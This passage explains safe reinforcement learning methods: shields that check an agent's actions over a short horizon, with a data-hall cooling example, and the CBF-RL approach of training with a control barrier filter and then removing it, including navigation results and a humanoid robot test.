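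At each step, the shield checks whether the agent's policy stays safe for the next $N$ steps. If it does, the agent proceeds. Otherwise, the shield copies the part of the value table that covers the reachable states and uses it to train a simulated agent in a model of the environment. A simulated shield corrects any unsafe action this agent picks, so the copied values come to include the effect of future corrections. The real agent then picks the action with the highest copied value most of the time, and the shield checks the chosen action before the agent carries it out.

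In the server hall, such a shield could replace 7 kilograms per second with 9 instead of 10, because it would predict the lower fan power. It could also avoid an action that saves power now but forces strong cooling two periods later. A short horizon $N$ can miss such delayed effects, but a longer one takes more computation.

Jin and colleagues found that even short horizons could be enough to find the best path in grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares. The agent also coped with changes to the environment without retraining. Safety depends only on the final check, so an error in the practice model can make the chosen action inefficient but not unsafe. A plant with continuous temperatures would first need a suitable grid of states or a different way of storing values.

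### Removing the filter after training

Some robots have too little computing power, or too noisy an estimate of their own state, to run a filter all the time. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use a control barrier function during training and then remove it. A closed-form projection corrects unsafe actions, and an extra reward term penalises proposals that break the barrier condition or lie far from the corrected action.

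The method was tested on an agent that has to cross a room with obstacles. The table gives the share of 1,000 random rooms in which the agent reached the goal.

| Training | With the filter in use | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When tested without the filter, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than an agent that had never had one. Adding the safety reward removed most of this dependence. But the reward alone did almost as well as the two together, so training with the filter added little to the final policy in this test. It helped more when random disturbances pushed the agent off course. Tested without a filter under these disturbances, the agent trained with both succeeded in 91.7% of rooms, compared with 87.6% for the agent trained with the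 reward alone. The filter also prevented collisions during training and made learning faster.

Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both parts. Without a filter, the real robot walked around obstacles even when its commands pointed straight at them, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high. With a policy trained without the method, the robot caught its feet on those stairs.

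The closed-form correction relies on short time steps, typically 0.01 seconds or less, because it uses the continuous-time barrier condition. It would not apply directly to a data hall with 15 minutes between decisions. Removing the filter would also be less useful in a hall, since there is plenty of time to run it. In the navigation test, removal raised the failure rate from 1% to about 7%.
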